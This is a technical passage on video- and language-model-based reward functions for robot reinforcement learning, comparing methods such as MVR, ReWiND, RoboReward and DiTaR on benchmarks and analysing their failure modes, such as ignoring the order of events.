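This loss is smallest when the two probabilities are equal, which happens when m − m′ equals ψ − ψ′. For example, if two segments score 0.30 and 0.24, f should average 0.06 higher over the first. A state that appears mostly in high-scoring segments therefore gets a high f.

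The camera angle also affects the video score, and front views often score higher than other views of the same movement. To reduce this bias, a second loss is applied to the embeddings that f first computes from each state. It trains the averaged embeddings of two segments to be about as similar to each other as ViCLIP's embeddings of their videos.

The agent doesn't receive f directly. The program keeps the ten state sequences with the highest video scores so far as a reference set, and the visual reward for a state s is an average over reference states s′:

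r(visual) = average of log σ(f(s) − f(s′))

r(total) = r(task) + w · r(visual)

Luo and colleagues chose the weight w separately for each task from 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. According to their conference slides, the visual reward should fade as the robot improves, because otherwise the robot may avoid finishing the task so it can keep a pose that looks good.

A state with the same f as the reference states earns a visual reward of log ½, or about −0.69, although the paper says the reward approaches zero when the robot's states match the reference set. A state whose f is lower by 1 earns −1.31, and one whose f is higher by 1 earns −0.31. Raising f therefore increases the reward less above the reference level than below it.

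In a sitting task, the average size of the visual reward at the end of successful episodes was about 23% of its value early in training. Matching the reference level can't explain so large a drop, because it would give a reward of −0.69, about a third of the lowest value the formula allows. If the program used the formula as printed, the seated robot must have scored well above the average reference state. This is plausible if the reference sequences include the approach to the chair.

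### Why MVR can favour running but not an order

MVR starts from video scores, but its final reward is again a function of single states. It can still avoid the frozen pose that a sum of frame scores favours, because a simulator state can contain more information than a single frame.

Suppose ViCLIP gives a score of 0.30 to a segment of a robot running and 0.24 to a segment of it frozen in either pose of the stride. If the state listed only joint angles, f would have to be equally low for both poses, so its average over a running segment would be low too. If the state also lists joint velocities, f can be higher for a leg swinging through a position than for a leg held still there. The robot can't swing its leg while frozen, so it has to keep moving to keep earning the higher reward. Luo and colleagues mention only proprioception and joint angles, but HumanoidBench, the benchmark they use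 for the humanoid, normally includes joint velocities in the state.

They also want the robot's mix of states to match the mix in the best videos, which for running would include every part of the stride. The formula encourages this only loosely. A robot whose states are all at the reference level earns slightly more than one that alternates between states well above and well below it. But the state with the highest f still earns the most, so the visual reward favours holding that state if the robot can.

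Averaging f over the states in an attempt discards their order. If the arm returns home after each press, an attempt that presses red then green can contain exactly the same states, velocities included, as one that presses green then red. Even if ViCLIP scored one attempt 0.30 and the other 0.20, f would have the same average over both. The proof about ordered goals therefore applies to MVR's visual reward, however good the video encoder is.

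The designer could get round this by adding a record of the red press to the simulator's state. Unlike an image encoder, f could use that record to give a green press more reward after a red one. The video scores would still have to be higher for the right order, and a 64-frame segment would have to include both presses.

### Image and video rewards on the same robot

Luo and colleagues compared MVR with a CLIP reward for single images and with RoboCLIP's single score for the whole video. The table shows the average return for nine HumanoidBench tasks, measured with the benchmark's task reward, which has a maximum of 1,000. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, TQC, and received the task reward during training.

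| Task | No visual reward | Image similarity | RoboCLIP | MVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 | 535 | 737 | 927 |
| Run | 648 | 15 | 501 | 749 |
| Stairs | 283 | 45 | 211 | 209 |
| Slopes | 515 | 163 | 494 | 735 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 850 | 919 |
| Sit, chair close behind | 822 | 294 | 554 | 861 |
| Sit, movable chair | 512 | 323 | 559 | 757 |
| Balance, fixed pivot | 257 | 654 | 216 | 300 |
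| Balance, moving pivot | 92 | 107 | 97 | 96 |

As expected, image similarity nearly ruined running but gave the best result for balancing on a fixed pivot. The other tasks fit expectations less well. Image similarity also did badly at both sitting tasks, although a single picture can show a seated robot, and it slightly improved walking.

A return of 15 for running also doesn't show why the robot failed. It might equally have frozen in a running pose or fallen over. When Luo and colleagues tested FuRL, which also uses image similarity, it reached only 13 on running. But it reached only 30 on standing, so an inability to represent motion can't be its main problem.

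RoboCLIP did better than image similarity on all four moving tasks. But on running, stairs and slopes it did worse than using no visual reward, so a video score doesn't necessarily help a robot move.

Comparing RoboCLIP with MVR is the most useful way to judge how to deliver a video score, because both used the same ViCLIP model and learning algorithm. MVR clearly beat RoboCLIP on walking, running and slopes, and matched it on stairs. MVR's reward at every step may explain its advantage, but so may the spacing of the frames. If ViCLIP receives eight frames from a whole 1,000-step episode, they are about 125 steps apart, too far to show a stride. Eight frames from a 64-frame segment are about eight steps apart.

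On ten Meta-World tasks, most of which have a visible end state, the differences were much smaller. Average success was 44% with no visual reward, 47% with image similarity, 51% with RoboCLIP and 54% with MVR. When Luo and colleagues replaced the dense task reward with a bare success signal, MVR still reached 51%. They didn't report results for the success signal alone, so it isn't clear how much the visual reward contributed to that 51%.

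### What else differed

The image and video rewards came from different encoders, trained on different data. The image encoder, CLIP, had 986 million parameters and the video encoder, ViCLIP, had 428 million, so the video reward's better results on running can't be due to a larger model. Those results could still be due to what each model learned rather than to the use of several frames.

An image-only variant of MVR comes closer to a fair test. It uses CLIP scores for images but otherwise keeps MVR's method, including the comparisons and the reference set. Luo and colleagues report that it did worse than MVR and conclude that scoring videos is essential. But the variant changed the encoder as well as the input. A test with repeated frames, like the one suggested earlier for RoboCLIP, would keep the encoder the same.

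Each humanoid result is an average over only three training runs, and the runs varied widely. For running with no visual reward, the standard deviation was 187, more than MVR's lead of about 100. In a separate comparison in the same paper, MVR's return for running was 581, below the 648 reached without a visual reward. MVR's return was 517 with a smaller version of ViCLIP. The result for balancing with image similarity is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 335.

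The learning algorithm can matter more than the visual reward. The original RoboCLIP, which used PPO and S3D, reached a return of 8 on running, compared with 501 for a version that used TQC and ViCLIP. The older encoder, S3D, probably doesn't explain the gap, because MVR reached 794 on running with it.

The task reward was present throughout, and for running it already rewards forward speed. Luo and colleagues found that the smallest weight on the visual reward, 0.01, worked best for running. At that weight, the visual reward can vary by only about 0.02 per step, while the task reward can reach 1. The visual reward therefore added at most a little to a task reward that already specified the goal.

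Without the task reward, MVR failed, with returns of 7.7 on standing, 2.6 on sitting and below 2 on running and slopes. One reason may be that the reference set contains the agent's own best attempts, which are all poor at first. Another may be that the visual reward is negative at every step, so if an episode ends when the robot falls, falling early keeps the total penalty small.

The visual reward appeared to correct a flaw in the task reward for sitting, which gives the robot credit for being close to the chair. The visual reward gave lower values to a robot sitting on the chair's leg, leaning on the chair or perched on its edge. Over 100 attempts, the correlation between the raw video score and success was 0.91. A single picture could show all of these differences in posture, so they don't demonstrate an advantage of video.

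### Scoring the video so far

*Video-Language Critic* produces a reward at every step. Its score at step t covers the video up to that point, so the reward can depend on earlier events as well as the current state.

The model starts from CLIP's image and text encoders. It embeds up to 12 frames separately, marks the embeddings with their positions, and passes them to a transformer along with the embedding of the task description. The transformer outputs the score directly. In tests on a different benchmark, this method chose the successful attempt in 80% of cases, compared with 60% for cosine similarity between separate video and text embeddings.

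Training combines two losses. One is contrastive, like CLIP's, with failed attempts as extra wrong answers. The other applies only to successful videos and penalizes any fall in the score over time. If S(t) is the score after t frames, it adds up

max(0, S(t) − S(t + 1))

over all the steps. For scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, the only penalty is 0.1, for the fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Adding this loss raised accuracy in the same tests from 80% to 88%.

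The experiments on Meta-World used 2,000 successful videos and 1,600 failures to train the critic. Another version of the critic learned from 698,000 episodes of real robots in other settings. The agents received the critic's score at each step plus a bonus for success, weighted 50 times as heavily so that it would outweigh the intermediate scores. The table gives success rates at the point in training where an agent with the handwritten Meta-World reward reaches 98%.

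| Tasks | Success signal only | With critic trained on Meta-World | With critic trained on other robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 easier tasks | 53% | 65% | 54% |
| 13 harder tasks | 62% | 91% | 72% |
| All 25 | 58% | 78% | 63% |

The harder tasks have higher success rates because the agents had longer to learn them. The critic helped most on these harder tasks. On some of the easier ones, the agent learned so quickly from the success signal alone that a better reward could add little.

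Another version of the critic learned from 40 of the tasks. On four harder tasks it had not seen, agents reached 79% with it and 42% with the success signal alone. The baselines were trained further on the same 40 tasks. LIV, which scores single images, reached 63%, and LOReL, which compares the first and last frames, reached 60%. RoboCLIP reached 51% even though it scores the whole video. For these tasks, a reward at every step apparently mattered more than the number of frames used to compute it.

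A known model of the environment made it possible to test the scores more directly, without training an agent. Given one successful attempt and five failures at an unseen task, the critic scored the successful one highest 80% of the time, compared with 46% for RoboCLIP and 17% for chance.

None of this tests whether the critic enforces an order of steps. The training failures came from replacing 70% of a demonstrator's actions with random ones, which rarely produces the right steps in the wrong order. The ranking loss could teach the critic to use history. In a video of a drawer opening and closing, the last frame looks like the first but has to score at least as high as every stage before it, so the critic has to use more than the current frame unless it scores every frame the same. However, a score that rose with the number of frames would also satisfy the loss, and it would reward a robot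 for letting time pass.

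## Models that judge progress from the video so far

Progress models have largely replaced plain similarity as rewards for robots. A progress model takes a task description and the robot's video, usually up to the present frame, and estimates how much of the task is complete. Its score, too, may rise merely because time passes.

The easiest way to label training data is to equate progress with time. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines progress at frame t of an expert's T-frame video as t/T, so frame 30 of 120 counts as 25% complete. This requires no annotation, but real progress is uneven. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reaching a major subgoal can advance a task suddenly, while searching or careful alignment can take a long time with little visible change.

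### What the earlier frames add

The proof about the red and green buttons doesn't apply to a model that scores the video so far, because the score at each step no longer depends on a single frame. The model doesn't even have to use the order of the frames it receives. It could, for example, register only which buttons the robot has pressed so far, and give 0 for green alone, 0.5 for red alone and 1 for both.

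| Attempt | Score after step 1 | Score after step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then green | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Green, then red | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Green twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right order now has the highest total, but the advantage is small in a longer episode. If the robot spends another 98 steps at home, both orders earn 1 per step, and the totals are 99.5 for the right order and 99 for the wrong one. To separate them clearly, the model has to detect the order and keep the score low for the wrong one.

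The advantage disappears if the designer rewards the change in progress at each step instead of progress itself. Only the first and last scores then affect the total reward, as with rewards for getting closer to a goal picture, and this model's final score is 1 for either order.

### Asking a general model for a percentage

In Generative Value Learning (GVL), Ma, Hejna and colleagues give Gemini 1.5 Pro, a generative video-language model, 30 frames from a video and ask what percentage of the task is complete in each. They don't train the model further. When the frames were in order, the model's percentages tended to rise steadily whatever the robot did. The researchers suspect the model had learned from ordered videos to treat the order itself as a cue.

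They therefore shuffle every frame except the first. The model then has to judge from the pictures how far the task has progressed, using the first frame as a reference point. Without it, many videos would be just as plausible in reverse. On 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets, the percentages mostly followed the true order of the frames, and more closely than LIV's scores did.

Shuffling the frames removes the misleading cue of elapsed time, but it also removes the order of events. Pressing red then green can produce the same 30 frames as pressing green then red, including the same first frame. After random shuffling, the model receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same percentages on average.

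In *ROVER*, Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (2025) tested GVL on attempts that went wrong. They inserted random actions into demonstrations from a simulated kitchen, which gave them 543 videos of 27 tasks, and computed true progress mainly from the distances between gripper, objects and goal positions. On nearly perfect attempts, GVL's estimates followed true progress reasonably well, as did estimates made from the frames in order. On incomplete attempts, both were often far off. When asked about events, both methods reported almost every event that happened, but only 20% to 50% of the events they reported had taken place.

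These errors were most common when the model had more than ten frames to consider. ROVER gives it only three at a time: the first frame of the current subtask, the previous frame and the new one. The model also splits the task into subtasks as it goes, such as grasping a door handle and then pulling the door open. If n of N subtasks are complete and the current one is a fraction p complete, overall progress is

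(n + p) / N

With one of four subtasks finished and the second half done, this gives 37.5%.

The three frames stay in order, but the estimates rise less automatically. On short tasks, such as switching appliances on or off, the three-frame window alone matched or beat GVL. Splitting the task helped further when it had many parts.

The subtasks give ROVER a memory much like a reward machine's state, but written in words. As with a reward machine, one wrong detection can cause errors in everything after it. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that unnecessary or invalid subtasks can make the progress estimate stop matching the task. They tested the estimates but did not use them to train robots.

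### Turning successes into failures

Most attempts by an agent in training fail, but robot datasets contain mostly successes. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates examples of failure by playing part of a demonstration backwards. If a video shows a robot grasping a cup and then runs in reverse for a few frames, the robot appears to drop the cup.

They train a small network to estimate progress from the frames so far. The target at frame t of a normal T-frame video is t/T. If the program cuts the video at frame i and adds the previous k frames in reverse, the targets after the cut are

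(i − 1)/T, (i − 2)/T, …, (i − k)/T

For a 100-frame video cut at frame 60 and rewound by 20 frames, the target rises to 0.60 and falls back to 0.40. When the instruction belongs to a different video, the target is 0 throughout.

The network could still estimate progress by counting frames instead of using what they show, so Zhang, Luo and colleagues mark the position of only the first frame. The table compares the resulting reward with others on Meta-World tasks that were not used to train the network. The first column shows how closely the score tracks elapsed time in successful videos, and the second shows how well it ranks failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. In both columns, 1 is perfect.

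| Reward | Rise in successful videos | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ReWiND without rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| ReWiND with every position marked | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LIV with further training | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GVL | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| RoboCLIP | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |

Marking every position improved the first result and worsened the second, as expected if the network had begun to rely on elapsed time. Video-Language Critic shows the same pattern more strongly, though here it was trained on only 100 successful demonstrations, without the failures used in its original training. A steadily rising curve on successful videos is therefore poor evidence that a model measures progress.

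On eight unseen Meta-World tasks, agents trained with ReWiND reached a success rate of 79%, about twice the rate with Video-Language Critic. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. In these experiments, the progress score guided the agent towards success but did not have to detect it, because a separate signal marked success. On the real robot, a person provided that signal.

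*RoboReward* describes two ways to create examples of failure without changing the robot's movements. The first pairs a video with a different instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at placing the pepper on a shelf and a failure at cleaning the pot. The second cuts the video short but keeps the original instruction. A generative model trained on these examples takes a video of the whole attempt as input and scores it from 1 to 5.

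Without the altered examples, the smaller trained model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points. With the changed instructions but without the shortened videos, it was 1.075.

The rubric defines every score by the final state, from no relevant change to every requirement met. The model receives the whole video, but the first and last frames are often enough to give the right answer. The rubric doesn't cover an attempt that reaches the right final state by doing the steps in the wrong order.

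### Accuracy and learning

*RoboReward* first used three simulated tasks to test whether a more accurate score trains a better robot. It took versions of a learned reward from different stages of its training and trained a policy with each. The correlation between accuracy on held-out attempts and the policy's final performance was 0.83. This is encouraging for testing rewards offline, without training a policy, but most of the rewards were versions of the same model. Two different models with equal accuracy might make different mistakes, and an agent may find one kind easier to exploit.

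They then tested 22 models on 2,831 real-robot episodes from 14 kinds of robot, with scores checked by people. Their larger trained model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. GPT-5 had an error of 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had 0.906. The general models date from 2025 or earlier. Errors varied widely between video sources; Gemini 3 Pro's was 0.395 on one and 1.491 on another.

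The ranking also held on a real robot arm, in 20 trials per task.

| Reward used in training | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| *RoboReward*'s larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgment | 75% | 90% |

Both tasks are short and have a visible end state, and the researchers leave longer tasks with several stages to future work. The results are good evidence for scoring whole attempts when the goal is an end state, but they don't extend to goals that depend on the order of events.

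### Rewarding familiar movement

A reward can also use a video model without estimating a percentage. VIPER, from 2023, trains a network to predict the next frame of expert videos. It then rewards each frame of the robot's attempt by how likely the network considered it:

r(t) = log p(frame t | earlier frames)

Diffusion Reward (2024) bases its reward on how uncertain a video-generating model is, given the recent frames. Such rewards seem suited to running, since each phase of a stride follows predictably from the last. But a movement can look familiar without bringing the robot closer to its goal.

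Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose DiTaR in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. DiTaR rewards an increase in familiarity, but it first needs an encoder that ignores irrelevant details such as lighting. To build it, they start by training a different encoder to help a network reconstruct the later part of a five-frame clip. The network also receives the instruction, which encourages this encoder to capture what the instruction leaves out. They then freeze the encoder and the reconstruction network, remove the instruction, and train a second encoder to supply the missing information.

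Call the second encoder's output z. Another network receives a noisy version of z, the preceding five frames and the instruction, and makes a prediction ẑ of the clean version. With m the number of components in z, the reward is

e(t) = average of |ẑ − z|² / m

φ(t) = exp(−e(t))

r(t) = φ(t) − φ(t − 4)

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over four steps, φ rises from 0.61 to 0.82 and the reward is 0.21.

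The table gives final success rates. Every agent also received the sparse task reward and a bonus for exploring.

| Added reward | 12 Meta-World tasks | 4 ManiSkill tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

VIPER and Diffusion Reward did worse than using no added reward on both benchmarks, and so did ReWiND on ManiSkill. DiTaR's lead probably comes mostly from its encoder. When Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simpler one and kept the reward formula, success on Meta-World fell to 67.2%. DiTaR also learned from large collections of real-robot video, whereas the other three learned from expert videos of the test tasks.

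They then altered successful videos without changing how any single frame looked. The table shows how much each reward changed, averaged over 16 videos from the public robot dataset Bridge and 16 other real-robot videos. A reward that detects the alterations should fall.

| Alteration | Videos | DiTaR | VIPER | Diffusion Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments shuffled | Bridge | −16.8% | −6.0% | −0.7% |
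| | Other | −9.2% | −11.8% | −2.5% |
| Segment looped | Bridge | −3.5% | −1.7% | −0.6% |
| | Other | −1.0% | +0.7% | +7.4% |
| Backward drift | Bridge | −2.4% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| | Other | −1.6% | +0.6% | +7.0% |
| Frames duplicated | Bridge | −21.1% | +7.0% | +0.9% |
| | Other | −26.4% | +5.3% | +6.8% |

VIPER's reward rose when frames were duplicated, probably because a frame identical to the last one is easy to predict. This could encourage an agent trained on it to stop moving, like the runner that held its best pose. DiTaR's reward fell sharply in the same test.

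DiTaR's weaker results matter more for a robot that undoes its own work, for example by closing a drawer it has just opened, because this movement has none of the visible jumps of a shuffled video. Backward drift, the closest of the four tests to this case, lowered DiTaR's reward by only about 2%. In a similar test, shuffling segments lowered ReWiND's reward by 15.9% on Meta-World videos but raised it by 19.1% on real ones.

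The reward formula limits DiTaR further. Without discounting, the intermediate values of φ cancel, so the total reward is the sum of the last four values minus the sum of the first four. A robot that runs well throughout has a steady φ and gets almost no reward after the start. Because each φ covers only ten sampled frames, φ also can't show which button the robot pressed a minute ago.

### One attempt, two scores

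The wording of an instruction can also mislead a model that reads it. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) wrote 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions for 2,390 robot attempts from *RoboReward*'s benchmark. One model scored the same attempt 1 when the instruction was "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 when it was "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

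The table shows how often a model gave the same attempt both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5). The last column covers paraphrases that turn an action into a result or the reverse.

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.3% | 19.2% | 25.7% |
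| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| *RoboReward*'s larger model | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |

These rates count an attempt if the verdicts for any two of its paraphrases, usually about nine, contradict each other. The share of individual paraphrases that reversed the original verdict was lower, at 10.1% for GPT-5.1 in the last column. *RoboReward*'s model started as Qwen3-VL-8B, so training on scored attempts more than halved the contradictions. Some of that gain may come from familiarity, since the training data came from the same collections as the test data.

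An agent usually trains with one fixed sentence, so it wouldn't receive contradictory rewards for the same attempt. But the designer can't easily tell whether that sentence makes failures look like successes. When Jeung and colleagues had models pick the best of several recorded attempts, the models with fewer contradictions picked better attempts, even when average accuracy was similar.

### Longer tasks

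Individual frames are harder to interpret in long tasks. When a robot has to pick up several objects, the first and second picks may look almost identical, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues note, and a short window of frames doesn't show how many picks came before. They recommend an explicit memory of which subgoals are complete, pending or undone.

*Grana* (November 2026) applies the same idea as ROVER to tasks lasting several minutes. A model estimates progress within the current subtask, and the program adds credit for the subtasks already completed. Training on 200 mostly short tasks improved the model's estimates on five long ones after adaptation. *Grana* also rejects elapsed time as a label, because subtasks vary in length and a failure can undo progress.

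*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) uses a reward based on a language model's plan, which a vision-language model checks against the images, plus a bonus when the policy is certain of its actions. In its tests on household tasks, such as finding a mug and picking it up, certainty correlated with success. But a policy can be certain and wrong, so the bonus has to be combined with the plan-based reward. *Robometer* (2026) describes a model that estimates progress and success at every frame and also learns from comparisons of whole attempts. These comparisons can include failed attempts without anyone having to label how complete the task was at each moment.

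Another way to keep track of the order of events is to summarize the video in words. In *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) have a model describe the changes in each ten-frame segment of a simulated household task, then score the combined description from 0 to 3. In one example, the robot must put a cup in the sink, turn the water on, turn it off and pick the cup up again. The final frame may not show whether it skipped a step. The evaluator almost never passed a failed attempt, and agents trained with its scores did better than those trained with image or embedding scores. However, the evaluator also receives the list of commands the robot carried out, so it may use that list, rather than the video, to determine that the water went on and off.

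The largest reported gain on long tasks comes from scoring whole attempts. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives every successful attempt a reward of 1. It embeds each failed attempt with a video model and rewards it according to its distance from the nearest group of successful ones. Using the nearest group avoids the blending that hurt RoboCLIP when it averaged demonstrations. On the long tasks of LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, the success rate rose from 17.3% to 98.6%.

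The simulator's success signal accounts for much of this result. Methods that used only that signal reached 91.7% to 94.0% on the same tasks, though they started from different policies. The signal also determines which attempts serve as examples for the rest, so if it checks only the final state, an attempt that does the steps in the wrong order can be used as an example.

Rewarding changes in progress causes another problem in long tasks. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Pixels* that a robot that carries an object almost to the goal and then drops it earns nearly the same total reward as one that never grasped it. They divide progress into levels and record the highest level reached, so a late failure doesn't erase earlier progress. With four equal levels, a robot that reached 80% before the drop keeps credit for three levels.

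### Goals without a percentage

Progress scores best suit goals, among the kinds described earlier, that consist of subtasks in a fixed order, provided each subtask gives a visible sign when it happens and the model retains that sign. For example, a person could mark the stages of "open the cabinet, take out the cup and fill it" as one third, two thirds and fully complete.

Running has no stages that mark progress toward completion. If the progress label is the fraction of the video elapsed, the same stride is labeled 50% complete at frame 50 of a 100-frame video and 25% complete at frame 50 of a 200-frame one, so the label depends on when the recording stopped. Progress on "Run ten laps" can be expressed as a percentage, but the model must count laps that look alike.

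Rewinding makes this worse. Suppose a demonstration shows a robot opening a drawer and then closing it along the same path. If the program cuts the video at the halfway frame i and rewinds it by k frames, the result looks exactly like the real demonstration k frames later. The normal target is (i + k)/T, but the rewound target is (i − k)/T. If both occur equally often, the best estimate is their average,

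½ [(i + k)/T + (i − k)/T] = i/T

so the model would learn that closing the drawer achieves nothing.

The same conflict can arise with back-and-forth motions such as scrubbing. ReWiND gave poor estimates for a successful demonstration of a two-armed robot scrubbing a plate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues suggest that the causes were a lack of two-armed robots in the training data, a partly hidden sponge and a poor camera angle. The labels are another possible cause, and one example isn't enough to tell which of these were responsible.

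Goals that specify an exact amount are difficult for a different reason. A demonstration of knocking three times ends at 100% progress, so a model trained on it never learns how a fourth knock should change the score.

An agent can make progress while acting in the wrong way. A cup that passes over the laptop still gets closer to the shelf, so a correct estimate of progress goes up, and the designer would need a separate penalty. The time-based label also discards speed, because a drawer that takes two seconds to open and one that takes ten are both labeled 50% complete halfway through their videos. As with ORCA, an agent that earns this score at every step would therefore learn to open the drawer quickly, even from slow demonstrations.
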